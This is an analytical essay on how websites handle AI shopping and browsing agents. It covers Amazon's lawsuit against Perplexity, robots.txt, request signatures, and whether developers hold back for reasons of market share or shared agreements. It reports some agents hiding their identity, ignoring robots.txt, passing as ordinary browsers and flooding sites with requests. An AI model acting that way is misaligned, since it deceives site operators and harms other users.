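Online shops and banks have more to lose from a bad visitor than a newspaper does, because an assistant may spend a customer's money there. Engadget's *Why some websites are blocking AI agents from accessing the web* describes several policies, most of which are based on something other than restraint.

| Company | What it does | What decides admission |
|---|---|---|
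| Amazon | Blocks Meta's assistant, Muse | Amazon's permission |
| eBay | Bans agents that buy for users unless it has agreed to them | eBay's permission |
| JPMorgan Chase | Blocks agents that use shared logins and read the screen to move money, where it can | Method of access |
| Delta | Has no integration that lets outside agents book flights on its website | An integration that doesn't exist |
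| Shopify | Lets compatible agents submit orders once the buyer confirms | Technical compatibility and the buyer's consent |
| Walmart | Is a retail partner for Muse, but its checks for human visitors can stop the assistant | Partnership, and passing the check |

JPMorgan and Shopify come closest to judging how an agent behaves. JPMorgan's finance chief, Jeremy Barnum, called the shared-login method "not secure" and warned that customers who hand over their details could be responsible for what an agent does. Shopify returns control to the shopper when she has to prove her identity. Both policies protect the agent's own user, but an assistant that fully complied with them could still harm other shoppers by placing 50 orders for a scarce pair of trainers and cancelling 49.

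Some refusals are accidental. Walmart says it didn't intend its checks to stop Muse, and Zillow, a property website, has acknowledged that its defences against data scraping sometimes block agents it permits. A considerate assistant can therefore lose access just because its visits are automated. Delta hasn't confirmed whether it deliberately blocks particular agents, so its place in the table may be due more to missing software than to policy.

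Amazon's stated reasons for blocking Muse concern both the agent's conduct and Amazon's commercial interests. Amazon says that Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing and seems to capture and store customers' login details (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). Meta had said at launch that Muse can't see passwords or payment methods, because it uses them from secure storage. Amazon also objects that agents bypass the personalised parts of its shopping pages. It wants shopping applications in general to operate openly and to respect a business's decision about whether to take part. The first requirement concerns conduct, but the second lets Amazon refuse any agent. Amazon asked Meta to remove Amazon's store from Muse, which suggests that it would have refused Muse even if the agent had operated openly.

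Amazon has its own feature, Buy for Me, which buys products from other brands' websites. Perplexity, which is in a legal dispute with Amazon, claims that Amazon objects to Perplexity's assistant because agents "don't have eyeballs to see the pervasive advertising" on Amazon's site, according to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity's AI shopping tools*. That objection would apply equally to a restrained assistant, because one that waits its turn and sends a single request doesn't look at adverts either.

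### Amazon v. Perplexity

Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 over Comet, a browser whose built-in assistant can log in to shoppers' accounts and place orders. Amazon alleges that the two companies agreed in 2024 to pause this kind of shopping, and that Perplexity later resumed it while presenting the assistant as an ordinary browser, according to Engadget's *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot*. In March 2026, a district court granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, which applies while the case continues. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the court thought Amazon was likely to win because Amazon hadn't authorised the visits, regardless of what its customers had allowed.

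On 4 August 2026, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, cancelled the injunction and sent the case back to the district court. Some reports made the ruling sound broader and more final than it was. Press Gazette wrote that Amazon had lost, and the summary at the top of *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) warns retailers and publishers of traffic that "no statute lets them bar".

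The judges asked who "accesses" Amazon's computers under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal law against hacking. Comet runs on the shopper's computer. Its assistant sends pictures of the browser window to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on where to go next. The browser, not Perplexity's servers, contacts Amazon. The judges credited the *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026) with the clearest account of this design. EFF, a digital-rights group, filed the brief in support of Perplexity with Mozilla and three other organisations.

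The judges concluded that the shopper accesses Amazon and the assistant is her tool. Amazon's claim under a similar California law failed for the same reason. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) adds that the judges worried Amazon's reading of the law could expose shoppers to criminal liability for helping Perplexity access the site.

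The judges also limited their ruling, writing, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). A footnote leaves Amazon free to regulate access through the terms its customers accept. The law firm Wilson Sonsini lists other claims that remain open, including interference with property and breach of a copyright law against bypassing technical locks.

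Amazon asked the court to reconsider, arguing that the ruling had weakened website owners' ability to set terms for AI agents (MediaPost, *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban*). The court refused on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Eleven days later, Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. On 1 December, a judge dismissed part of that complaint but let Amazon's claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads go ahead (Eslinger, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*, 2026).

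Amazon can therefore still block Comet if it can recognise the assistant, but it can't expect federal hacking law to support the block when the assistant works as the judges described. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) likewise stresses that the court ruled on the facts before it. A browser that runs in a developer's own data centre contacts the shop directly, so a court might treat it differently.

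That gives developers an incentive to run assistants on users' own computers. Wilson Sonsini advises developers to avoid direct connections between the developers' computers and the sites their tools use. Sites also find it harder to tell visits from a user's computer apart from ordinary shopping. An assistant that runs in a data centre and announces its name could face more legal risk than one that runs on a laptop and doesn't, even if the first behaves better.

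The ticket example has a real precedent in a 2007 case that Ticketmaster won against RMG. Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law and runs the blog that published McCarthy's analysis, understands the facts this way: RMG supplied software that ticket brokers used to grab scarce seats, and relayed their requests so that Ticketmaster would block fewer of them. Goldman asks whether, on the Ninth Circuit's reasoning, Ticketmaster should have pursued only the brokers. He also thinks a court could examine how much a supplier does for its users and treat it as the responsible party beyond some point, though nobody knows where that point is.

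Goldman sees no easy answer to how much power websites should have. Amazon had clearly said it didn't want the visits, and site owners need to be able to fend off attacks. But owners will also claim more control than they need, and ordinary people could face legal trouble for visiting a site without checking its terms. The appeals court thought an injunction against Perplexity "would impair consumer choice". The same power that lets a ticket site exclude an assistant for sending fifty requests would let a shop exclude one for comparing its prices with a competitor's.

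### An assistant that gives its name is easier to refuse

Publishers' robots.txt files provide a rough test of whether websites treat restrained assistants better. Only Anthropic promises to obey the file, yet Claude-User and Perplexity-User face the same 26% disallow rate in TollBit's North American sample. In Europe, Claude-User has a small advantage, with a disallow rate of 9% against 13% for Perplexity-User.

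TollBit's count shows that Anthropic's promise hasn't persuaded North American publishers to leave Claude-User off their lists more often than a fetcher that makes no such promise. The equal rates don't prove that publishers are indifferent to the promise, though. An owner who believes that Perplexity ignores robots.txt has little reason to name its fetcher there, and may block it with Cloudflare's software instead, which TollBit's count wouldn't include.

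Claude's promise to obey the file puts its users at a disadvantage. If 26% of sites disallow both fetchers and only Claude-User obeys, Claude's users average 7.4 points in the earlier example. Users of an assistant that ignores the file get at least 10, and 12 if it also gains from unrestrained conduct elsewhere. In that second case, obeying the file widens the gap from 2 points to 4.6.

Technical blocks could close that gap, but only against assistants that sites can recognise, and some pass for ordinary visitors. Suppose 26% of sites try to refuse all agents but recognise the unrestrained one only half the time. Its users then lose access to 13% of sites and average 10.4 points, still 3 more than users of the assistant that identifies itself. If sites tried to exclude only unrestrained assistants but recognised them half the time, more than a third of sites would have to take part before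 users of the restrained assistant averaged more points. That is twice the share needed if sites recognised unrestrained assistants every time.

Refusing a popular assistant can also cost a gatekeeper money. If each order brings a shop $3 in profit and the assistant's extra requests cost it 10 cents, the shop does better by admitting it, even when those requests slow the site for other shoppers. The shop would rather other merchants excluded the assistant, so merchants face a smaller version of the developers' dilemma. Amazon is in a better position than most merchants to refuse, because its customers can easily shop there without an assistant.

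### What a signature can prove

Signatures are meant to stop one program from borrowing another's name. A program's name in a web request is only a line of text, and anyone can write "Claude-User" there. Web Bot Auth, a standard that engineers are drafting at the IETF, makes the name checkable. It works in four steps:

1. The operator creates two linked numbers, called keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public one at a web address.
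2. When its assistant requests a page, the operator's software uses the private key to calculate a signature from details of the request, such as the site's address and an expiry time.
3. The site fetches the public key and uses it to check the signature.
4. If the check succeeds, the site knows that the holder of the private key signed this request. A copied signature is useless at another site or after it expires.

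OpenAI began signing its ChatGPT agent's requests this way in 2025, and the card networks have built related schemes for purchases. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, announced in October 2025, uses the same kind of signature and can pass on details that help a shop recognise a returning customer. Mastercard's Agent Pay gives an agent a payment token tied to the cardholder's consent, so the shop and the bank can tell that an agent is paying and for whom.

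Adoption is far from complete. Amazon says Muse, which launched in September 2026, doesn't identify itself at all. Developers also have less reason to sign than they did before July 2026. Until then, Cloudflare's verified label got a bot into many sites by default. New Cloudflare domains now refuse signed agents on pages with ads, just as they refuse unsigned agents that give their names.

A signature also doesn't show how its owner behaves. If OpenAI signs fifty requests for one pair of seats, all fifty signatures are valid. Perplexity-User identifies itself and openly ignores robots.txt, and a signature would confirm its identity but not change its behavior. A signature also normally identifies the operator rather than the user, so 100,000 fans using one assistant would look like a single visitor. If ten of them told it to misbehave, a ticket site that judged by signature would have to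 admit all 100,000 or refuse them all.

Lee and Becker note that many companies run agents for thousands of other businesses, so a site may trust a large payment firm without trusting everyone who uses its tools. They propose that each request carry a line naming the operator behind it, so that a site owner's decision about that operator applies however the request arrives. But they admit that such trust may not extend beyond "the users who can afford to be identifiable". Sites that refuse unknown programs by default could turn away a considerate assistant because its small developer has no reputation.

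But a reliable name does let a gatekeeper keep a record of past behavior. Fans at a ticket sale may never compete with each other again, but their assistants' developers deal with the same seller at sale after sale. That restores the repeated dealings that cooperation depended on in Axelrod's tournaments.

Suppose an assistant earns its users 12 points per sale by flooding a seller's site and 10 by holding back, and the seller catches flooding one time in ten. On average, a flooding assistant gets through ten sales, worth 120 points, before the seller excludes it. If the seller then refuses it for the next three, its users average 9.2 points over the 13 sales, less than the 10 they would have averaged with restraint. A gatekeeper that rarely notices misconduct can make up for that with longer exclusions, as long as the assistant can't come back under another name.

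### Limiting the conduct itself

Sites can often limit what each person can do instead of judging which assistants are restrained. For example, a restaurant can accept one entry per person, or an employer can cap applications, as OpenAI does. These limits keep users of restrained assistants from losing out to other users but don't give them an advantage.

Counting people is the hard part. A ticket seller could use the card networks' schemes to treat each card as one person, but someone with three cards would get three entries and someone without a card would get none. Lee and Becker say private rate limiting is worth exploring for people and companies that need privacy. It would cap how often a visitor can act without revealing their identity.

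A small charge per request could do the same job without identifying anyone. If fifty requests are worth $2 more to a fan than one, but cost her $2.45 more at 5 cents each, she does better to send one. The charge makes her take into account part of the load she causes. Cloudflare's marketplace for charging crawlers and TollBit's paywall already do something similar for publishers' pages, although their prices are meant to pay publishers for content. A site that relies on a charge would admit any assistant that pays, regardless of how it behaves elsewhere.

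Gatekeepers mostly act on harm to themselves. A ticket seller has good reason to stop requests that crash its site, but it sells every seat whether the buyers waited patiently or had assistants that sent the most requests. An employer wants fewer applications, while a job board that charges for adverts may not mind how many arrive. Nobody can refuse a car entry to a road because of the app that sent it there, so a navigation assistant gets no better access by sending some of its users the long way round.

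## Would a provider with a large market share hold back in its own interest?

A navigation assistant can't rely on gatekeepers to reward it for spreading its users across different routes, but its provider may still have a selfish reason to do so. If the provider serves many of the drivers on a road, much of the delay that each of its users causes falls on the others.

Ana and Ben's job applications are the simplest case. Suppose one provider served them both and wanted only for its users to win as many interviews as possible in total. It would hold back for both, because they would then win 12 between them instead of 6.

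### How much restraint a market share makes worthwhile

On the earlier pair of roads, the slow road always takes 60 minutes and the fast one takes 60 minutes multiplied by the share of drivers on it. Suppose a provider serves a share *s* of all drivers and cares only about their average time, while everyone else takes the fast road. If the provider moves a share *d* of all drivers to the slow road, the fast road takes 60(1 − *d*) minutes. The fraction *d*/*s* of its users are on the slow road and take 60*d* minutes longer, so its users average

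60(1 − *d* + *d*²/*s*)

The average time for the provider's users is lowest when the provider diverts half of them (*d* = *s*/2). Its users then average 60(1 − *s*/4) minutes, and everyone else takes 60(1 − *s*/2) minutes.

| Provider's share of drivers | Share of all drivers it diverts | Its users' average | Everyone else's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 57 minutes | 54 minutes |
| 50% | 25% | 52.5 minutes | 45 minutes |
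| 100% | 50% | 45 minutes | – |

The first row shows the developer from the earlier example, which sent half of its users down the slow road. No other split would have given its own users a shorter average trip, although this one looked like a sacrifice.

When a provider with market share *s* holds back, its users save 15*s* minutes on the original 60-minute trip, and everyone else saves twice that. A larger provider therefore has a stronger reason to hold back, but its app also falls further behind its rivals' in a comparison. If users leave as a result, the provider diverts fewer drivers and everyone saves less time. If its share dropped from 50% to 20%, for example, the 45-minute trip that people left to get would take 54 minutes.

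Several providers can have this reason at once. Suppose *n* equal providers serve all the drivers, and each minimises its own users' average time. If each diverts a fraction *d* of all drivers, the total diverted is *nd*. Each provider stops diverting when its own fraction plus the total equals its market share, so *d* + *nd* = 1/*n*. Together they therefore divert 1/(*n* + 1) of all drivers.

| Equal providers | Drivers diverted | Average trip |
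|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 45 minutes |
| 2 | 33% | 46.7 minutes |
| 4 | 20% | 50.4 minutes |
| 10 | 9% | 55 minutes |

A monopoly would save 15 minutes, two competing providers would save 13.3, and ten would save only 5. Providers also respond to one another. If one of two providers diverts two more drivers than is best for its own users, the other does best by putting one of its own drivers back on the fast road.

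### When a large share gives no reason to hold back

In the road example with leakage, the fast road takes 75 minutes multiplied by the share of drivers on it, and selfish drivers fill it until both roads take 60 minutes. A provider can shorten trips there by holding back only if it has more than a fifth of all drivers, because otherwise the other drivers can fill the fast road without its users. Suppose a provider has half of the drivers and puts 15% of all drivers on the fast road and 35% on the slow one. Every selfish driver is already on the fast road, so nobody is left to take the empty space. The fast road then takes about 49 minutes, and the provider's users average 56.6.

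In the restaurant lottery, a provider with any unrestrained rivals loses by holding back, even if it serves 900 of the 1,000 diners. Only a provider that served all 1,000 would lose nothing by entering each user once.

A provider must also choose routes for its users as a group. The 50 AI agents in Ezaki and colleagues' main experiment made up all the traffic, but each chose for itself, and nearly all of them picked the same road. An assistant that finds the best route for each user separately would do the same, however many users it had. Its developer would have to judge it by the average trip across all its users, because judging it by individual users' ratings would penalize every diversion.

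### Airlines that delay their own flights

Airports provide a real-world test, because one airline may run hundreds of flights a day from the same crowded runways. When it adds a flight at a busy hour, some of the planes it delays are its own. Brueckner (2002) worked out in *Airport Congestion When Carriers Have Market Power* that an airline with an airport to itself takes account of all the delay it causes, while competing airlines take account only of the delay to their own flights. An airline with half the flights would therefore ignore half the delay it causes.

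Mayer and Sinai (2003), in *Network Effects, Congestion Externalities, and Air Traffic Delays*, tested this idea on 66.4 million American flights at more than 250 airports between 1988 and 2000. They measured delay, which averaged about 30 minutes, as the extra time a flight took compared with the fastest flight on the same route that month. They measured concentration as the sum of the squares of the airlines' shares of flights at an airport. An airport with a single airline scores 1, one with four equal airlines scores 0.25, and the average in their data was 0.40.

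Delays were shorter at more concentrated airports, as the theory predicts, but the effect was modest. Departing flights would be delayed 3.8 minutes less at an airport with a single airline than at the average airport. Following the same airports over time gave a reduction of only one to two minutes. This second estimate is more cautious because it is less affected by differences between airports, such as runways and weather.

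Mayer and Sinai also found that an airline may knowingly choose delay. Flights leaving hub airports, where passengers change planes, took up to 7 minutes longer than flights leaving other airports. Nearly all of that extra delay fell on the hub airline's own flights, because it schedules them close together so that passengers can connect quickly. A navigation provider that served every driver in town might likewise tolerate a jam at 8:30 if all its users wanted to reach work by 9:00.

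No airline dominated LaGuardia Airport in New York, and the regulator had capped the number of flights per hour. After it lifted the cap, airlines rushed to add flights, and the airport soon accounted for about a quarter of all U.S. flight delays of more than 15 minutes.

Later evidence is mixed. Ater (2012), in *Internalization of congestion at US hub airports*, found that when the hub airline has a larger share of flights, busy periods last longer and delays within them are shorter, as if the airline were spreading out its flights to protect itself from delays. Bilotkach and Lakew (2019) tracked airports from 1993 to 2009 and found strong evidence for Brueckner's result in 1999, the year he had studied, but only weak evidence in other years.

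### Do small rivals fill the gap?

In 1995, the economist Joseph Daniel argued that a dominant airline wouldn't cut its flights to ease crowding, because it would expect small competitors to add their own until the airport was as crowded as before. He found that flights at Minneapolis–St. Paul were too tightly bunched for an airline that was trying to limit its own delays.

Brueckner and Van Dender (2007), in *Atomistic Congestion Tolls at Concentrated Airports*, showed that both views follow from one model with different assumptions about the dominant airline's rivals. Small airlines that ignore their own effect on delays keep adding flights as long as each one makes money. If the dominant airline cuts ten flights, delays fall, flying becomes more profitable, and the small airlines add ten. If the rival is instead one large airline that also cares about its own delays, it adds between five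 and ten. Small airlines replace fewer flights when passengers don't see the airlines as interchangeable, for example because of frequent-flyer schemes.

Something like the first case happened at Chicago O'Hare. According to Resources for the Future's *Using the Price System to Reduce Airport Congestion*, the Federal Aviation Administration persuaded United and American to cut their flights there, and smaller airlines filled the gap. This is the same leakage as in the road example.

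The evidence from daily schedules is less clear. Daniel and Katherine Harback later tested 27 major airports and, according to Brueckner and Van Dender, found signs at only a few that airlines take their own delays into account. Daniel treats the bunching of flights as a sign that the dominant airline ignores its own delays, while Mayer and Sinai think the airline accepts the resulting delays in exchange for quick connections. Mayer and Sinai also found that other airlines flew hardly more at hub airports in hours when the hub airline flew less, so small airlines don't seem to fill every gap in its schedule.

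Even if airlines take full account of the delay they cause their own flights, about two-thirds of the problem remains on average. Morrison and Winston (2007), in *Another Look at Airport Congestion Pricing*, assumed that airlines do this and calculated the share of delay it would cover at 74 American airports in 2005. The average was 33%, with 44% at Minneapolis–St. Paul, where one airline dominated, 20% at LaGuardia and 15% at Los Angeles. Charging each airline for the delay it imposed on others would have been worth an estimated $2.7 billion a year. The study can't settle whether airlines really take their own delays into account.

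### How large are the assistants' shares?

Some assistants have a larger market share than most airlines do. *Three Strategic Bets on AI's Future*, by Cohen, Hage-Youssef and colleagues, uses worldwide data from the market research firm Sensor Tower on the mobile apps of seven assistants. The table gives its December 2025 figures for three of them. The other four, Copilot, DeepSeek, Perplexity and Grok, had about 9% together.

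| Assistant | Share of daily users | Daily users | Monthly users who open it on a given day | Revenue per daily user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 78.5% | Over 390 million | 43.5% | 2.4 cents |
| Gemini | About 12.5% | Over 60 million | 17% | 0.18 cents |
| Claude | About 0.5% | About 2.5 million | 19.5% | 7.6 cents |

These shares depend on what is counted. They leave out business contracts and Gemini's use inside Google's search engine and Chrome. Gemini has 16% as many daily users as ChatGPT, but about 40% as many monthly users, because its users open it less often. The figures are also a year old, and Claude's share has probably risen since.

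If these were shares of drivers on the first pair of roads, self-interest would lead OpenAI to have ChatGPT divert 39% of all traffic, and its users' trips would average 48 minutes instead of 60. Claude would divert one driver in 400 and save its users an average of 4.5 seconds, so Anthropic would have almost no selfish reason to do it.

But a provider's reason to hold back depends on its share of the traffic on a particular road, the buyers in a ticket sale or the applications for a job. Suppose one driver in ten asks an assistant for directions, and 78.5% of those drivers ask ChatGPT. ChatGPT then directs under 8% of the traffic, and holding back would save its users just over a minute. Airlines' shares also vary by airport. In November 2000, Delta dominated Cincinnati's airport, where concentration was 0.91, while no airline dominated LaGuardia, where it was 0.22.

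A small company can also have a large share of one market. A service that only sends job applications might account for most of the applications one employer receives, even though few people have heard of it. Claude's users are concentrated in richer countries, especially the United States, while Gemini's are more often in large markets where most phones run Android, such as India. Most ticket buyers in San Francisco could therefore be using one assistant, and most in Mumbai another.

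### Harm to people who don't use the assistant

Self-interest can lead a provider to protect its own users from one another, but not to protect anyone else. If a monopoly navigation provider sent half a town's traffic past a school, self-interest would give it no reason to consider the children's safety. A provider that served every job seeker would limit applications only as far as too many applications hurt the applicants themselves, and would ignore the hours recruiters spend reading them.

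The assistants' rules on robots.txt also show that a large market share isn't enough to produce restraint. ChatGPT has the largest share but doesn't promise to obey the file, while Anthropic, with a tiny share, does. Perplexity is small too and makes no such promise, so a small share doesn't explain Anthropic's rule either. When an assistant opens a page against a newspaper's wishes, the newspaper bears the immediate loss. ChatGPT's users would suffer only later, if the paper published less, and so would people who read the paper directly.

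Concentration also has drawbacks. Mayer and Sinai cite earlier research that found dominance at a hub gave airlines significant power over fares. Brueckner and Van Dender note that an airline with this power has a reason to cut flights that is unrelated to congestion, since fewer seats mean higher fares. An outsider could similarly mistake a provider's self-serving limit on bookings for consideration for others.

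In the road example, merging four equal navigation providers into one would cut the average trip from 50.4 minutes to 45. For someone who makes 220 trips a year and values her time at $12 an hour, that is worth about $20 a month. If the monopoly then charged her $25 a month more, she would be worse off. If there were only two providers to begin with, merging them would save her time worth about $6 a month. Competition law also restricts mergers like these.

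### Does a growing market make switching less of a threat?

A developer can lose market share without losing users if the market grows fast enough. Between May 2023 and December 2025, ChatGPT's share fell from 89% to about 79%, while its daily users rose from 122 million to 392 million. Cohen and colleagues looked at 15 major AI model launches and found that total daily users rose around every one, by an average of about 14% over 30 days. When Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for instance, ChatGPT gained users too.

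This pattern doesn't show that launches caused the growth, as Cohen and colleagues point out. Several launches overlapped, and the market was expanding anyway. Totals also don't show how many users joined and left, since an app can lose a million users to a rival and gain a million newcomers in the same month.

In early 2026, after OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon, many users moved to Claude in a campaign known as QuitGPT. According to Robert H. Smith School of Business' *New Study Finds AI Assistant Market Isn't Zero-Sum* (2026), Daniel McCarthy, who co-wrote the study, said that OpenAI's active users were "basically flat" immediately afterwards while Anthropic's went "way up". People evidently can change assistants quickly when they object to something a company does, and a company whose user count stays flat still loses share in a growing market.

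Suppose a developer has 50 million of a market's 100 million users, and 2.5 million leave because of its restraint. If the market grows by 50 million people and the developer attracts 20 million of them, it ends with 67.5 million users, 35% more than it started with, so it may feel little pressure to drop the restraint. But its share has fallen from 50% to 45%, which slightly weakens its selfish reason for holding back.

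Growth also makes the first choice of assistant more important. A new user has no stored history tying her to any assistant, so a restrained one can lose her before she has tried it, and its developer's records of departing customers would not include her. More users also mean more assistants at each ticket sale, so growth increases the need for restraint, although it also makes the losses easier to bear.

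This protection is unlikely to last. ChatGPT's daily users rose by 26% around the release of OpenAI's o1-preview model in September 2024, but by only 5% around the release of GPT-5 in August 2025. Cohen and colleagues expect competition to get harder as growth slows or investors become less patient. If the market in the example stopped growing, the provider would lose 2.5 million users by holding back, instead of gaining 17.5 million.

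## Can developers agree to hold back together?

Competing providers could get the benefits of a merger by agreeing to hold back. In the earlier road example, merging four equal navigation providers cut the average trip from 50.4 minutes to 45. If the four stayed separate but each sent half of its users down the slow road, trips would also average 45 minutes, and they would still have to compete on price.

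But each provider could do better by breaking the agreement. If one sent all its users down the fast road while the other three kept their word, its users' trips would take 37.5 minutes instead of an average of 45, and the other providers' users would average 48.75. Companies therefore need a reason to join an agreement and a reason to stay in it.

### Promises that take effect once enough rivals join

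Joining is riskier for companies that sell job assistants. Suppose there are five of equal size, and a company that limits applications loses $3 million a month in subscriptions. Each company that adopts a limit also makes recruiters more likely to read the applications they receive. Customers of all five companies then get more interviews, which is worth $1 million a month to each company.

| Companies with a limit | Monthly result for each of them | Monthly result for each of the others |
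|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | $0 |
| 1 | –$2 million | $1 million |
| 3 | $0 | $3 million |
| 4 | $1 million | $4 million |
| 5 | $2 million | – |

A company that limits applications alone loses $2 million a month, so no company wants to go first. The companies can remove that risk by promising to adopt the limit only once a set number of them have signed. Treaties often work this way. The Paris climate agreement, for example, took effect only after at least 55 parties, responsible for at least 55% of the world's emissions, had joined.

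If the limit takes effect with four signatures, the four signers gain $1 million each and the fifth company gains $4 million, so every company would prefer to be the one that stays out. A threshold of five solves that problem, because a company that refuses to sign blocks the limit and gets nothing, instead of the $2 million it would gain by signing. But any company can then veto the agreement, including one that sells only mass applications and would lose its business under a limit.

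Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield applied this reasoning to AI companies in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They worried that competition would lead companies to spend too little on safety, and listed five things that make cooperation more likely. Four correspond to numbers in the table: a larger gain when everyone cooperates, a smaller loss for a company that cooperates alone, a smaller gain from defecting while others cooperate, and a worse result when nobody cooperates. The fifth is trust that the others will keep their word.

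A threshold can't supply that trust, because a company can sign and then cheat. With all five limits in place, a company that secretly dropped its own would make $4 million a month instead of $2 million. Suppose the others drop theirs as soon as they find out, and everyone then makes nothing. Over two years, an honest company makes $48 million. A company that cheats makes $24 million if the others find out after six months, and $72 million if they find out after 18 months. The agreement is stable only if the others would notice within a year.

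How quickly developers notice a breach depends on the restraint. Anyone can check a limit on job applications by opening an account and asking the assistant to send 500. Websites can check whether a page fetcher obeys robots.txt if the fetcher identifies itself, which Meta's Muse reportedly doesn't do. But outsiders can rarely tell which pages a company used to train a model.

### The carmakers' braking pledge

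In March 2016, twenty carmakers with over 99% of the American market promised to make automatic emergency braking standard on virtually all their light vehicles by September 2022. These brakes act when a car is about to hit the one in front and the driver doesn't respond. The pledge came out of talks with NHTSA, the road-safety regulator, and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. NHTSA expected the pledge to make the brakes standard about three years sooner than a regulation would, and the institute estimated that this would prevent 28,000 crashes.

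The pledge had no penalties, but the two bodies published each company's progress every year. In the 2017 model year, four of the twenty companies had the brakes on more than half of their vehicles. By August 2020, ten had reached the 95% target two years early, while General Motors and Fiat Chrysler were still below half.

This is encouraging evidence that companies can keep a shared promise, but keeping this one took little sacrifice. The brakes protect the buyer as well as the people in the car ahead, so a carmaker could advertise and charge for them. The required performance was also modest, since a car could qualify by slowing by 10 miles an hour before impact in a test at 12 or 25 miles an hour. An agreement that needs every company's signature tends to settle at a level the most reluctant will accept. In 2024, NHTSA adopted a binding rule with much harder tests.

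### Washing machines and smog

CECED, the appliance makers' trade association, brought together companies with over 90% of European washing-machine sales. They agreed to stop making and importing most machines in classes D to G of an energy label that ran from A to G.

In January 1999, the European Commission found that the agreement restricted competition, since the companies competed partly on efficiency. It allowed the agreement anyway, calculating that buyers would recover the higher price through lower electricity bills within 9 to 40 months and that the environmental benefit to society was more than seven times the extra cost.

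The US Justice Department had taken a different view of an earlier agreement. In January 1969, it sued the four main American carmakers and their trade association over work they had presented as cooperation against smog. Since the 1950s, the companies had shared patents and research on pollution controls. The government alleged that they had also agreed that none would install a device before the others.

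In 1964, the carmakers told California that they couldn't fit exhaust controls before the 1967 model year. After the state approved devices from independent manufacturers, the carmakers managed to fit controls for 1966. The companies settled the case in 1969, before trial, without admitting wrongdoing.

Both agreements had a public purpose and covered most of an industry. CECED's members could still make machines as efficient as they liked, whereas the carmakers had allegedly agreed that nobody would do better than the rest. Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* reports that European regulators fined carmakers about $1 billion for the same conduct. The companies had worked together on emissions technology and then agreed not to exceed the legal requirements.

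This distinction is hard to apply to AI assistants. A recruiter would see a shared limit of 12 applications a month as a minimum standard of consideration, like CECED's. But a job seeker who wants to send 500 would see it as an agreement that no assistant will serve her better than the rest, like the one the carmakers allegedly made.

### What European law would ask

The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors include a chapter on sustainability agreements. They define sustainability broadly enough to cover social aims as well as environmental ones, though it isn't clear that a working ticket site would count. The Commission is unlikely to object to a shared standard that meets all of these conditions:

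- Any interested competitor can take part in setting it.
- Companies that don't want to follow it don't have to.
- Members can go beyond it.
- Members share only the sensitive information that the standard requires.
- Outsiders can adopt it on fair terms.
- It doesn't raise prices or reduce quality significantly, or else the members' combined market share is no more than 20%.

A group of assistants that included ChatGPT would probably have more than 20% of the market, so approval would depend on the agreement's effect on price and quality. A rule that each assistant sends one ticket request instead of fifty might pass, because if every assistant followed it, fans would have the same chances as before and the site would work. But the standard must be voluntary, so the fifth company in the table could still profit by staying out.

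An agreement that fails these conditions can still be legal if its benefits outweigh the harm and consumers get a fair share of the benefits. Under the guidelines, companies may need an agreement when the first to act would lose out. Benefits to society also count, as long as the people who buy the product largely overlap with those who benefit. For example, drivers who pay more for cleaner fuel also breathe the cleaner air.

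Limits for job seekers would meet this test if they raised everyone's interviews from 3 to 6, as in Ana and Ben's case. A promise to stay off newspapers' pages would be harder to justify, because most of the benefit goes to publishers. Supporters would have to argue that an assistant's users also depend on newspapers surviving.

### A shared way to refuse AI training

AI companies have recently made a similar promise to one another's publishers, though it concerns training rather than what assistants do for users. On 30 October 2026, Kevin Kelley, who works on technical standards at Anthropic, submitted a draft to the IETF, the internet standards body. A site owner who doesn't want AI companies to train on the site adds two lines to robots.txt:

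`User-Agent: __usage_ai-training`
`Disallow: /`

The owner no longer has to name each company's crawler. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the same day that they would honour the line, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google, Microsoft & OpenAI Plan To Honor Shared AI Training Opt-Out*. Their plans differ in timing and effect.

| Company | When it will honour the line | How it fits with the company's other controls |
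|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Began on 30 October 2026, with the rollout continuing | A rule that names ClaudeBot overrides it |
| OpenAI | "In the coming months" | Existing crawler rules still apply |
| Microsoft | From 1 February 2027 | A separate setting covers the use of pages in live answers |
| Google | During 2027 | It can also keep a site's pages out of answers in the Gemini app |
| Meta | No commitment, though it supports the idea | – |

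The line doesn't cover fetchers that open pages to answer a user's request. Someone who asks ChatGPT what a newspaper reported this morning can still get an answer from the newspaper's page, even if the owner has objected to training. Anthropic has a separate control for Claude-User, its fetcher for such requests. The line doesn't keep training crawlers away either, because it covers how companies may use a page, not whether they may fetch it. Google's arrangement comes closest to affecting users, because it links the line to an existing control that also determines whether Gemini can draw on a page when it answers.

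The companies may have found it easier to agree on limits to training because users barely notice them. A model that never trained on one newspaper gives much the same answers as one that did, but users notice at once when an assistant won't open an article. Every company that joins also loses nearly the same amount, because each gives up the same sites.

Publishers doubt that the line will protect them. In Digiday's *WTF is the AI training opt-out policy token?*, Paul Bannister of the media company Raptive points out that none of the companies has promised not to buy data from others that ignore the line. A page could then reach the model through a third party, which would be the simplest form of leakage.

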